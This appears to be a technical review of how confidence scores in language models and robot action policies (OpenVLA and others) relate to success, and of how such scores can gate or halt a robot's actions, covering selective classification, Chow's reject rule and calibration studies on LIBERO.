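*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), a test of factual knowledge, uses the second rule. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it did not get right. That share was only 4% for two Gemini 4 models. The third-lowest share, 8%, belonged to a small model, LFM3-1.7B, and a model that refused every question would have a share of zero, so a low share means little unless the model also answers a good number of questions.

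The usual robot success rate scores holding still the same as failing, which sets $\lambda$ to zero. Developers who tune a policy to raise that rate therefore have no incentive to make the robot hold back.

### When confidence does control abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, provide the best evidence that a model's confidence can affect whether it answers. They gave four language models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability of the chosen answer. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The models abstained in 27% to 82% of cases. For GPT-4o, the confidence recorded earlier had about ten times as large an effect on abstention as the difficulty of the question or its wording.

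To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They subtracted the model's average activity over 25 low-confidence answers from its average over 25 high-confidence answers. Adding this difference while the model processed new questions should raise its confidence, and subtracting it should lower it. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the most subtracted to 7.0% with the most added. About two-thirds of the effect came from probability moving between the abstention option and the real answers.

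Confidence clearly influenced when the models abstained, but abstaining did not make them much more reliable. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, its coverage (the share of questions it attempted) fell to 43%, and it got 69.1% of those right, so its selective risk (the failure rate among attempted questions) fell only from 36% to 31%. An external threshold on its answer probabilities could have done better. After temperature scaling, those probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions. If that held for these questions, and the threshold let through the same 43%, at least 81% of the answers it let through would have been correct. The case is weaker for Gemma, for which the paper gives an AUROC of 0.81 in one place and 0.62 in another.

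The prompt also had to encourage the models to abstain. It offered abstention as a numbered option, warned that some questions might have no correct answer and advised that "it's better to be safe than sorry". Even so, Llama 3.1 70B abstained only 4% of the time, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. In a later phase, they told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a given level. Gemma rarely did so until the researchers reworded the instruction.

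### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

Image generators can also assign a misleadingly high likelihood to images unlike those they trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of generator on photographs of everyday objects such as dogs and trucks. The generators assigned a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they had trained on.

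A follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), suggested that this happens because the images a model usually generates are not the ones to which it assigns the highest density. Suppose a model treats a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log density of an image $x$ is then $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2$ plus a constant, so the image with the highest density is all zeros, a uniform grey. But $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is about 3,072 for a typical sample, with a standard deviation of only 78, so the model will almost never generate anything close to uniform grey, even though the grey image has a density about $e^{1536}$ times that of a typical sample. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*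 (2021) notes that the failure is most likely when the new images are simpler than the training data.

If a robot's camera lens is covered, the image will be almost uniformly black, and a density model trained on kitchens might assign it a higher likelihood than any kitchen image. Engineers who use such a model to detect unfamiliar scenes should therefore be suspicious of unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones.

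The finding does not apply directly to action probabilities. An image generator estimates $p(o)$, the likelihood of the observation, while a policy estimates $\pi(a \mid o)$, the likelihood of an action given that observation. The action probabilities add up to 1 for every image, including the black one, so a high value does not show that the scene is familiar. The high-dimensional geometry still matters for flow-matching policies, because an action chunk can have hundreds of coordinates. The chunk with the highest density could be an average motion that the policy almost never produces.

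### What carries over to robots

Token-based VLA models learn with the same loss as language models, so the language-model evidence gives some reason to expect that after imitation their confidence will be decently calibrated as a forecast of the operator's next movement, but not of success. Godwin found that OpenVLA's confidence was no better than chance at picking out failures until the training included outcomes, which fits this distinction.

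A VLA model that outputs only movements also has no way to express doubt. For example, OpenVLA's seven action tokens include no equivalent of "I don't know". Kumaran and colleagues' language models could abstain by choosing a fifth option, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues could ask theirs whether an answer was true. A planner that writes its plans in words is closer to these language models because it can decline in words.

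Robots also act in a closed loop, where each movement changes what the camera sees next. Answering a quiz question usually doesn't change the next one, but a slightly misplaced grasp can put the robot in a position that no demonstration covers. The robot has then caused its own distribution shift, and Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration is worse under distribution shift. Small risks also accumulate. If each of 20 action chunks has an independent 1% chance of ruining the task, only about 82% of rollouts succeed. The loop also helps, because the robot can sometimes recover from a mistake and a gate can intervene at each new image.

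Small fine-tuning sets probably also cause overconfidence. Fine-tuned policies often memorise their demonstrations, as Jang, Kim and colleagues noted when they developed MG-Select. Once a model predicts every demonstrated action correctly, it can reduce its loss further by pushing the probabilities of those actions closer to 1, and the 50 demonstrations of a LIBERO task do little to constrain its confidence in scenes they don't cover. In this respect, a fine-tuned VLA model may resemble the overconfident classifiers of 2017 more than it resembles a language model that has only been pre-trained on vast amounts of text.

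Reinforcement learning could sharpen the probabilities further. Suppose a left grasp succeeds 70% of the time and a right grasp 60%. If the policy chooses left with probability $p$, its expected success rate is $0.7p + 0.6(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1$. Training only for success therefore pushes the policy toward 100% confidence in the left grasp, even though that grasp fails 30% of the time.

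A brief search found no direct measurement of how reinforcement learning changes a VLA model's action probabilities or their calibration. The nearest evidence is in *ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, on simulated tasks. Videos of the rollouts became steadily more alike during training, while the success rate levelled off early. This is consistent with sharper action probabilities, but similar videos do not establish that the probabilities sharpened, and the policy had started from a single demonstration.

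Sharper probabilities can also improve calibration. In the earlier example of two grasps that each succeed 98% of the time, an imitator's confidence is 0.5. If reinforcement learning made the policy always choose the left grasp, its confidence would rise to 1, and the gap between confidence and success would shrink from 48 percentage points to 2. But this would not help a gate if the policy's confidence were also close to 1 in the rollouts that failed.

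## What a gate needs from a confidence score

Research on when a machine should withhold a decision long predates robot foundation models. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) studied machines that read printed characters, some of them smudged or badly printed. The machine could either name a character or reject it, and Chow looked for the rule with the lowest expected loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) then described how the error rate depends on how much the machine rejects. A gate on a robot has much the same job, except that it accepts or rejects a proposed movement.

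### Coverage and selective risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, call this kind of problem selective classification and judge a system by its coverage (here, the share of rollouts that the gate allows) and its selective risk (the failure rate among them). For $n$ rollouts with confidence $c_i$, outcome $y_i$ (1 for success, 0 for failure) and a threshold $\tau$,

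$$\mathrm{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[c_i \ge \tau], \qquad \mathrm{selective\ risk} = \frac{\sum_i (1-y_i)\,\mathbb{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}.$$

Suppose a robot attempts the wine bottle task 100 times and succeeds 80 times. An engineer sorts the rollouts by confidence and splits them into four equal groups:

| Confidence group | Successes out of 25 | Coverage if the gate allows this group and all higher ones | Selective risk |
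|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 24 | 25% | 4% |
| Second | 22 | 50% | 8% |
| Third | 19 | 75% | 13% |
| Lowest | 15 | 100% | 20% |

A stricter gate makes a robot more reliable but less useful, which El-Yaniv and Wiener call the risk-coverage trade-off. Any gate can avoid all failures by refusing everything, so they asked whether a classifier could guarantee zero errors and still answer a worthwhile share of cases. It can if an engineer has a finite list of candidate classifiers and knows that one of them is perfect. The system then answers only when all the candidates that fit the training data agree. They also constructed cases with linear classifiers, of which there are infinitely many, where the same guarantee forces the system to refuse everything. Robot engineers have no list that is sure to contain a perfect policy, so a gate that guarantees zero failures may have to refuse every action.

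A network's own probabilities can make a very good gate, at least when they are probabilities of the outcome that counts as success, which in image classification is the correct label. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) used a classifier's highest class probability as its confidence. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, their classifier was wrong about 6% of the time when it had to answer every case. When it answered only above a confidence threshold, it still answered 79% of cases and was wrong on 0.9% of those.

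### Setting the threshold from costs

If an engineer can put a price on each outcome, the best threshold follows. Let a success cost nothing, a failure cost $C$, and withholding the action cost $d$, which includes the delay and the time of whoever takes over. If the probability of success is $p$, acting costs $(1-p)C$ on average. The robot should therefore act only if

$$(1-p)\,C < d, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > 1 - \frac{d}{C}.$$

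This is an instance of Chow's rule, which *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) summarises as abstaining whenever the expected loss from a decision exceeds the loss from rejecting. If breaking the bottle has a loss of 100 and holding still has a loss of 2, the threshold is 0.98. For a dropped towel with a loss of 4, it is 0.5. The earlier rule for a language model that may refuse to answer is the same formula with $C = 1+\lambda$ and $d = 1$, because refusing gives up the one point for a correct answer, while a wrong answer gives up that point and loses $\lambda$ more.

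The formula only works if $p$ is the actual success rate. If rollouts with a confidence of 0.98 succeed only 90% of the time, the gate lets them through at an average cost of 10 each, when holding still would have cost 2. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. A robot could similarly have a threshold for each task or each stage of a task, as in Zollo and Zemel's halting rule.

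ECE can be low even when the confidence score is poorly calibrated near the 0.98 threshold. Even if every test rollout at that confidence level succeeds, an engineer needs 149 of them to rule out a success rate below 98% at the usual 5% significance level, since $0.98^{149} \approx 0.049$.

The costs can be hard to specify, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to avoid specifying them. An engineer can cap the selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise the selective risk.

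A cap on selective risk can still admit rollouts that aren't worth attempting. In the table, a cap of 15% admits the top three groups. If the penalty is 10 for a failure and 2 for withholding action, the six failures in the third group add up to 60, compared with 50 for withholding action in all 25 cases. The cap admits that group only because the two groups above it bring the average failure rate down.

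A gate can lower the failure rate only if its confidence score ranks rollouts better than chance. Calibration matters less when past outcomes are available. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method needs only a score that ranks cases, and it chooses the threshold from labelled examples, with a statistical guarantee on the resulting risk. Calibrated probabilities are necessary when the threshold must be set from costs alone, for instance on a new task with no record of failures.

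### When a stricter gate does worse

A score can rank rollouts well overall and still fail at the top of its range. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, proves that raising the threshold never lowers the accuracy of the remaining decisions if and only if the score has no "inversion zones". Writing $S$ for the score and $Y=1$ for success, this means that for any two thresholds $a < b$,

$$P(Y=1 \mid a \le S < b) \;\le\; P(Y=1 \mid S \ge b).$$

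The success rate above $a$ is a weighted average of the rate in the band from $a$ to $b$ and the rate above $b$, so raising the threshold to $b$ helps only if the rate in the discarded band is lower. A sufficient but not necessary condition is that a higher score never comes with a lower chance of success. Doku calls these conditions straightforward and recommends checking them on held-out data before using a gate.

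Memorised movements could easily create an inversion zone in a robot policy. Suppose 50 rollouts have a confidence between 0.8 and 0.95, and 45 of them succeed. Another 20 have a confidence above 0.95, but in many of these the policy repeats a memorised reach after somebody has moved the bottle, and only 12 succeed. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot fails in 13 of 70 rollouts, or 19%. With a threshold of 0.95, it fails in 8 of 20, or 40%.

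Doku's own data come from recommendation systems, online shopping and hospital records. In the hospital data, a model assigned 10,000 patient stays to types of care. It was right 35% of the time overall, but 86% of the time on the 8% of cases where it was most confident.

Gating worked much less well on film ratings when the test ratings came from a later period than the training data. The confidence score was the number of earlier ratings for the user or the film, whichever was smaller. Withholding the least certain 10% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but withholding 25% increased it to 1.035. Recomputing the thresholds on recent data didn't help, because tastes had changed and the score no longer ranked the predictions correctly. Disagreement among five models was a better score, and withholding the 25% of predictions on which they disagreed most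 reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001. The evidence about changes over time comes mainly from this one data set. If the result generalises, a robot that has seen many demonstrations in a kitchen could be wrongly confident after somebody rearranges it, and a new threshold would not fix this.

### Comparing scores without choosing a threshold

Researchers often want to compare confidence scores before choosing a threshold. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024) finds faults in all the usual summary numbers. AUROC, for example, measures only how well the score ranks failures below successes, not how many failures there are. Suppose policy A succeeds 95% of the time and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.6, while policy B succeeds 60% of the time with an AUROC of 0.9. B looks better by AUROC alone, although A is safer at most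 thresholds.

The most common alternative, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), averages selective risk over all levels of coverage. It accounts for the number of failures but gives too much weight to failures at high confidence. Among 100 rollouts, a failure ranked first by confidence adds about seven times as much to the AURC as one ranked 50th, because it makes the selective risk 100% when the gate allows only one rollout, 50% when it allows two, and so on.

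Traub and colleagues propose averaging the *generalised risk* instead, which divides the failures that the gate allows by all cases, including those it withholds. For a score $S$ with success rate $s$, the resulting measure is

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,s\,(1-s) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-s)^2,$$

where lower is better. Policy A gets 0.020 and policy B gets 0.104. With this measure, a failure with the highest confidence counts about twice as much as one ranked 50th. When they used it to compare 13 confidence scores on six data sets, the top three changed on five of them.

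This average is meant for comparing methods, and Traub and colleagues still consider selective risk suitable for describing one system at a fixed threshold. For a robot that might break a bottle, selective risk at a fixed threshold is more informative than the average. If a failure is fifty times as bad as holding still, nobody would use a lenient threshold, so an average over all thresholds includes many that are irrelevant. Traub and colleagues suggest averaging over only the relevant range in such cases.

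### Choosing a motion asks less of the score

A gate needs scores that are comparable across scenes, while a selector does not. Suppose two grasps on a clear table succeed 95% and 80% of the time and have scores of 0.6 and 0.5. On a cluttered table, two grasps succeed 40% and 20% of the time and have scores of 0.9 and 0.8. A selector picks the better grasp on both tables. A gate with a threshold of 0.7 blocks both grasps on the clear table and allows both on the cluttered one.

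*Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Pre-trained Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning Policies* (Wu, Lee et al., 2024) improves how robots select an action. The robots choose from a grid of possible actions, many of them nearly identical. For each action, the method adds up the probabilities of its neighbours, then takes the action with the highest total instead of the single most probable one. This tends to move the gripper toward the middle of an object and away from isolated high-probability points.

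The totals depend on the size of the probabilities as well as their order, so Wu and colleagues first calibrate the probabilities with temperature scaling. For PerAct, one of their three policies, the success rate was 38.2% with ordinary selection, 38.5% with the new method alone and 41.4% with calibration as well. For RVT, the figures were 60.2%, 60.7% and 62.3%. The standard errors were about 1.2 percentage points, so the gain for RVT could be noise. The benefit was clearer for the third policy, CLIPort, when small distracting objects were on the table. Its average score on a block-stacking task dropped from 95% to 80% with ordinary selection, but only from 98% to 97% with the new method.

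Calibration can therefore matter for selection too. But Wu and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it matched the demonstrated action, so their calibrated probabilities are still action likelihoods, not the success probabilities that Chow's rule requires.

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, use uncertainty to change how the robot acts, without ever withholding an action. They measure how far the model's token probabilities $p$ are from complete certainty and from a uniform spread:

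$$u = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_{\mathrm{certain}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_{\mathrm{uniform}}).$$

The robot nearly always takes the most probable token when $u$ is low and samples more freely when $u$ is high. The model also spreads its visual attention more widely when $u$ rises above its recent average. With these adjustments, OpenVLA's success rate rose from 75.7% to 81.5% on LIBERO and from 36.1% to 55.6% on three pick-and-place tasks with a real robot.

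These substantial gains show that token probabilities contain information about when to try something different. But part of the method deliberately discards the overall level of uncertainty by subtracting the recent average. This helped on LIBERO's long tasks, where the success rate was 63.3% when visual attention followed the change in uncertainty and 55.4% when it followed the level. The subtraction also removes whatever the scene as a whole contributes to $u$, which a gate may need to detect a scene where the robot will fail. In one condition of a harder variant of the long tasks, OpenVLA never succeeded, with or without SCALE. The robot acted in every rollout, although holding still would have been better.

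### Hundreds of checks in one rollout

Chow's machine made one decision per character, but a gate may have to make hundreds in a single rollout. Suppose it checks every step and has a 1% chance of a false alarm each time. Over 300 independent steps, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95,$$

so the gate stops about 95% of the rollouts that would have succeeded. To stop only 5% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 5,800 steps. Checking less often also helps. If the robot executes 16 actions from each chunk and the gate checks only new chunks, there are 19 checks, and a 1% rate stops about 17% of good rollouts.

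False alarms are rarely independent in practice. Consecutive camera images look almost the same, so one odd moment may set off several alarms in a row, and the gate then stops fewer good rollouts than the formula suggests. An engineer can avoid the independence assumption by recording the highest uncertainty in each of many successful rollouts and setting the threshold so that only 5% of these maxima exceed it. However, Tang and colleagues found that OpenVLA's entropy also spikes briefly in successful rollouts, so a threshold set this way may be too high to catch some real failures.

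If the robot can resume after a false alarm, the loss from each one is smaller but still adds up. With a 1% false alarm rate per step, the robot pauses an average of three times in a 300-step rollout. If each pause counts as a loss of 2, the total is 6 per rollout. Without a gate, a robot that fails 5% of the time, with a loss of 100 per failure, loses an average of only 5 per rollout. The pauses would therefore add more loss than the gate could prevent.

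Repeated checks can also justify a lower threshold at the start. Suppose the robot has a 90% chance of success before it moves. With $C = 100$ and $d = 2$, it should hold still under Chow's rule, because acting has an expected loss of 10. But if a second check just before the grasp could reliably identify the attempts that were about to fail, the robot could start moving and stop at that check one time in ten, for an expected loss of 0.2. This works only if nothing can go wrong before the second check.

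### How much the choice of score matters

In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) tested whether a gate's decisions depend more on the confidence score or on the threshold. They used classifiers that recognise what a person is doing from first-person recordings and body-worn sensors. The classifiers were right about 64% of the time on the EGO4D data set, 46% on GTEA and 97% on iAssist.

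The researchers compared seven scores. Four were simple formulas applied to the classifier's output probabilities, such as their entropy or the gap between the top two. Two measured uncertainty over 30 runs with parts of the network randomly switched off, and one used the average of three separately trained classifiers. They set each threshold to give all the gates the same coverage. On EGO4D, each of the other six scores led to the same decision as entropy in about 98% to 99% of cases. This is a strong result, since two unrelated scores would agree only half the time at 50% coverage. It is a little weaker for strict gates, because if two gates each allow 10% of cases and disagree on 2% of all cases, each blocks a tenth of the cases the other allows.

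The choice of threshold mattered far more than the choice of confidence score. Acting on only the most confident 10% of EGO4D cases cut the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%, whereas replacing entropy with the gap between the top two probabilities changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Even the stricter threshold would be inadequate for many robots, because by Chow's rule, acting on that 10% as a group is worthwhile only if a failure is less than about five times as bad as withholding action.

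To see whether the same pattern held for collisions, Gaus and colleagues connected the EGO4D classifier to a simulated robot that had to go left, right or straight through a narrow passage. As they loosened the threshold, the collision rate rose from 7% to 35%. Four of the scores produced nearly the same collision rates when the robot acted equally often under each. Collisions increased substantially when the robot's fallback was to drive straight ahead instead of waiting safely. The simulation is very stylised and assigns the seven human activities to the three directions by an arithmetic rule, so its collision rates are weak evidence of how a real robot would use the classifier.

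The gates also needed a reasonably competent classifier. Gaus and colleagues trained the same network on 5% to 70% of the data and found that uncertainty began to rank errors reliably at an accuracy of about 33% on GTEA, 58% on EGO4D and 70% on iAssist. Below those levels, the ranking was weak and varied between training runs. The levels differ too much to give a general minimum for robots. A gate can also fail to help a classifier that exceeds the level for its dataset. The full GTEA classifier was well above 33%, but when the researchers removed half the frames from its recordings, its error rate was 56% both with and without the gate.

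Classifiers at every level of competence had trouble with unfamiliar activities. When the researchers left some EGO4D activities out of the training data, the classifier was more confident on those activities than on the ones it was trained on, with an average top probability of 0.738 against 0.663. As a detector of unfamiliar activities, uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.35, worse than guessing, and it did little better on the other two data sets. Its AUROC on EGO4D reached 0.67 when the missing activities were the rarest ones. A gate built on any of these scores could therefore let a robot act in situations its training did not cover.

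Gaus and colleagues did not test VLA models, and they note that their findings may not apply where errors build up over a sequence of actions. The close agreement between scores may not hold for VLA models either, because their classifiers produce one set of probabilities, for the label that counts as correct. OpenVLA produces seven token probabilities, and gates based on them can disagree depending on how an engineer combines them.

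## How closely action confidence matches success rates

To gate a robot on its action probabilities, an engineer needs to know how often it succeeds at each level of confidence. Zollo and Zemel measured this for four VLA models that output tokens: OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA. They ran versions fine-tuned for LIBERO on four of its suites. Spatial varies the layout, Object varies the objects, Goal varies the instruction, and the fourth consists of ten long tasks. They also tested two compressed versions of OpenVLA, which store each of the model's numbers in 8 or 4 bits, on every suite except the long tasks, for a total of 22 combinations of model and suite. Each combination had 500 rollouts, with 50 starting arrangements for each of ten tasks.

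For most of the study, Zollo and Zemel measured confidence as the average probability of the selected tokens at the first camera image, before the robot moves. They chose this moment because a robot in an open environment should signal uncertainty as early as possible. They sorted each set of 500 rollouts by confidence into 12 equal bins to compute the expected calibration error (ECE).

### Confidence before the first movement

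Each cell gives the success rate, the ECE and the Brier score, in that order.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 82.8% / 0.088 / 0.150 | 88.0% / 0.060 / 0.108 | 75.8% / 0.151 / 0.207 | 53.2% / 0.381 / 0.398 |
| OpenVLA, 8-bit | 84.4% / 0.070 / 0.138 | 87.6% / 0.057 / 0.110 | 76.0% / 0.140 / 0.205 | not tested |
| OpenVLA, 4-bit | 82.2% / 0.067 / 0.149 | 85.0% / 0.091 / 0.135 | 71.2% / 0.161 / 0.231 | not tested |
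| MolmoAct | 86.0% / 0.113 / 0.134 | 93.6% / 0.046 / 0.062 | 84.6% / 0.129 / 0.146 | 77.2% / 0.175 / 0.205 |
| UniVLA | 97.2% / 0.162 / 0.064 | 96.2% / 0.082 / 0.054 | 95.8% / 0.116 / 0.066 | 93.2% / 0.134 / 0.092 |
| NORA | 89.4% / 0.099 / 0.105 | 96.0% / 0.210 / 0.090 | 88.0% / 0.065 / 0.111 | 67.4% / 0.184 / 0.260 |

OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated in the suites where they succeeded more often. UniVLA and NORA showed no clear pattern, and NORA had its highest ECE in the suite where it did best. Zollo and Zemel suggest that the difference may come from what the tokens represent. In OpenVLA and MolmoAct, each token belongs to one dimension of the movement, such as a shift to the left, and training adjusts its probability directly. UniVLA's tokens are abstract codes that a decoder turns into motion, and NORA's tokens encode a whole action chunk in compressed form. The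 probabilities of these tokens may therefore be less closely related to success.

OpenVLA may simply be about equally confident everywhere and look well calibrated only where the tasks are easy. A confidence of 91% in every rollout would have given an ECE of 0.03 on Object, 0.08 on Spatial, 0.15 on Goal and 0.38 on the long tasks, which is close to what Zollo and Zemel measured. NORA succeeded in 96% of its Object rollouts, but its ECE implies an average confidence between 75% and 83%, so it was badly underconfident there.

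In a related check, Zollo and Zemel replaced every confidence value in a combination with that combination's average and recomputed the scores. They concluded that the match between average confidence and average success explains only part of the pattern. The Brier scores generally changed little, which suggests that variation in confidence between rollouts added little to the forecasts.

A forecaster who always predicts a suite's success rate $s$ gets a Brier score of $s(1-s)$, which is 0.142 for OpenVLA on Spatial. The policy's confidence scored slightly worse, at 0.150, and it did worse than the constant forecast in all 22 combinations, by about 0.001 to 0.149. The comparison is a little unfair, because the constant forecast requires a record of past rollouts and the policy's confidence doesn't. Confidence can also rank rollouts usefully despite a poor Brier score. But an engineer who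 already has test results for a task would predict success better from the average success rate than from the policy's unadjusted confidence at the first image.

Zollo and Zemel are more positive and consider the confidence signal informative, partly because its ECE is fairly low in several settings. They caution that a low ECE in one setting does not guarantee good calibration in another. Low ECE is also weak support for using confidence to decide whether a robot should act, since a score that never varies can have a low ECE too.

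The tests were also easier than real use. All 11,000 rollouts were simulated, the models had been fine-tuned on the benchmark, and the scenes were mostly like those in their training data. Zollo and Zemel reasonably justify using simulation by saying that measuring ECE on physical robots would take thousands of attempts. They warn that the results are not evidence that these policies are safe in the real world. Their method also doesn't cover flow-matching policies, which Huang and colleagues point out have no comparable token probabilities.

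### Confidence during the task

A robot can often move a little and look again before it does anything risky. Zollo and Zemel tested whether confidence becomes more reliable as it does so. They measured the calibration of OpenVLA and its 8-bit version on Spatial, Object and Goal at 100 points in each rollout, from 0% to 99% of its length.

In all six settings, the ECE and Brier score improved sharply until about the halfway point, then levelled off or worsened. The gap between average confidence in successful and failed rollouts also tended to be widest around the middle. UniVLA showed a similar rise and fall. This pattern is better evidence that confidence is informative than the scores at the first image are, because confidence in successful and failed rollouts separates as their outcomes diverge.

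A plausible cause of the later decline is that the policy can stay confident in its movements after the task has failed. Suppose the wine bottle rolls off the table 60% of the way through a rollout. The chance of success drops to zero, but the policy still has to choose a next movement. If the arm is in a familiar position, the policy may assign a high probability to carrying an empty gripper toward the rack. It may be just as confident about the movements that usually end a demonstration.

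A gate that waited for the most reliable confidence values would often intervene after the robot had touched the object. In the wine bottle rollouts that Zollo and Zemel illustrate, the robot is gripping the bottle or about to touch it between 20% and 40% of the way through.

An engineer also can't know the halfway point of a rollout while it is still running. Zollo and Zemel calculated it afterwards from each rollout's length, and suggest that a working system could estimate progress from elapsed steps or camera images. Using each rollout's final length also makes successes and failures harder to compare. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues explain that LIBERO stops a rollout as soon as the task succeeds but lets a failing one run until a time limit. If a success takes 100 steps and a failure runs for 200, their halfway points are at steps 50 and 100, when the robot may be doing different things.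 Some of the gap in confidence between successes and failures could reflect this difference in timing.

Zollo and Zemel also tried averaging confidence over time. Averaging over the latest five steps improved the Brier score around the middle of the task, but not always the ECE. Averaging over all steps so far improved the Brier score throughout the task but generally made the ECE worse. This longer average gave failed rollouts relatively low confidence but pulled all the values closer together. Even the least confident group at the end of the task had high confidence, though almost none of its rollouts succeeded. The longer average may still be a good choice for a gate, because an engineer who has data on past outcomes can set the threshold inside that narrow range.

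### Averaging over rephrased instructions

Rewording an instruction can change a policy's confidence even if the meaning stays the same. Zollo and Zemel treat this variation as noise and average it out with a prompt ensemble. The language model GPT-4o-mini writes 20 rephrasings of the instruction, for example replacing "pick up" with "lift" or "grasp". The policy processes the same camera image with each rephrasing, and the average of the 20 confidence values becomes the new score. The robot still makes the movements the policy produced from the original instruction.

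For full-precision OpenVLA, the ECE fell from 0.088 to 0.053 on Spatial and from 0.060 to 0.036 on Object, about 40% in both cases. On Goal it fell from 0.151 to 0.116, or 24%. The method did much less for the other models, which Zollo and Zemel tested only on Spatial. The ECE fell by 7% for NORA and 3% for UniVLA, and rose by 1% for MolmoAct. For OpenVLA, the gains held up with two other ways of asking for rephrasings, and more rephrasings generally helped.

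OpenVLA's new ECE values on Spatial and Object are about as low as this test could show. With about 42 rollouts in a bin, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated policy an ECE of roughly 0.04 under the binned formula. The Brier scores improved by only 3% to 4%. Averaging therefore brought OpenVLA's confidence closer to its success rate but added little information about which rollouts would succeed. Zollo and Zemel say this is expected of a method that reduces noise. Another possible cause is that OpenVLA is less confident when the wording is unfamiliar, which would lower an average confidence that had been too high.

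The rephrasings often led to different movements. Zollo and Zemel compared the first movement under each rephrasing with the original one, leaving out the gripper. All six remaining dimensions matched in 13% of cases on Spatial, 43% on Object and 10% on Goal. Allowing each dimension to differ by one bin raised these figures by only about three percentage points. The average differences were small, at 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the gripper command almost never changed. But most of the probabilities averaged into the score belong to movements the robot never makes. The score could work as a forecast for the whole task, but it is a poor check on the movement the robot is about to make.

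### Rescaling each action dimension

OpenVLA and MolmoAct use a separate token for each dimension of a movement, so Zollo and Zemel could measure calibration for each one. Within a single setting, the expected calibration error of one dimension was up to twice that of another, and no dimension was consistently the best or worst calibrated. They suggest that uneven training data may cause these differences, because nearly every demonstration includes opening or closing the gripper, while large wrist rotations are rarer.

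The usual repair for a miscalibrated score is Platt scaling. It passes the confidence $c$ through an S-shaped curve, $\sigma(\alpha c + \beta)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to fit a set of past outcomes. Action-wise Platt scaling fits a separate curve to the top probability $p_d$ of each dimension $d$ and then averages the results:

$$\tilde{c} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7} \sigma(\alpha_d\, p_d + \beta_d).$$

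Suppose a robot succeeds in 76% of past rollouts, and the gripper token has a probability of 0.99 whether or not the robot succeeds. The best curve for the gripper is then flat at 0.76, so this token no longer inflates the score. If the wrist token has a higher probability in successful rollouts, its curve slopes upward, and differences in its probability still affect the score. A single curve for the average of all seven tokens cannot treat these two tokens differently.

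Zollo and Zemel tested the method on MolmoAct and the three versions of OpenVLA, using the Spatial and Goal suites. They randomly split the 500 rollouts of a suite 1,000 times, each time fitting the curves on 100 rollouts and measuring the ECE on the other 400. Separate curves consistently gave a lower ECE than ordinary Platt scaling, by almost 20% in some cases, and also did better than the other standard methods they tried. The method doesn't change the robot's movements and adds negligible computation.

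Fitting these curves requires outcomes from the same ten tasks, including failures. OpenVLA would fail about 24 of every 100 rollouts on the Goal suite, which is acceptable in simulation but could cause a lot of breakage in a real kitchen. It is also unclear how much the method would help a gate. Ordinary Platt scaling with a positive $\alpha$ keeps the rollouts in the same order, so at a given coverage the gate blocks the same ones. Action-wise scaling can change the order because it gives some dimensions more influence than others, but Zollo and Zemel compare the methods only on calibration. Tang and colleagues also argue for weighting the dimensions differently, and they choose the weights by how well the resulting score separates failures from successes.

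### Halting before the bottle falls

Zollo and Zemel's halting rule for the wine bottle task uses a different confidence threshold at each stage, because normal confidence varies from stage to stage. In one successful rollout, confidence near the end was acceptable for that stage but would have been too low at others.

In another rollout, confidence started high and dipped just below the threshold at the 20% mark, as the robot tried to grip the rounded glass. The robot got hold of the bottle, and confidence recovered on the way to the rack. Confidence then fell quickly as the robot began to set the bottle down, possibly because of the awkward grip, and the bottle did not end up securely on the rack. There were at least two chances to intervene. Halting at the 20% mark could have prevented the grasp, and later the robot could have put the bottle back on the table.

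But low confidence during the grasp was not a reliable warning, because the rule's false alarm also came at that stage. Halting both rollouts would prevent one failure and one success, which is worthwhile if a broken bottle is much worse than a delay.

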